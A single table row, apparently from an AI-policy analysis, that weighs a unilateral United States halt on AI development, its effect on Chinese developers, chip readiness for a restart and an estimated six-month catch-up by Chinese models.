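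| Halt by the United States alone | Gives Chinese developers less to learn from, but doesn't stop their own research | American chips stay ready for a sudden restart | Chinese models might catch up in about half a year |
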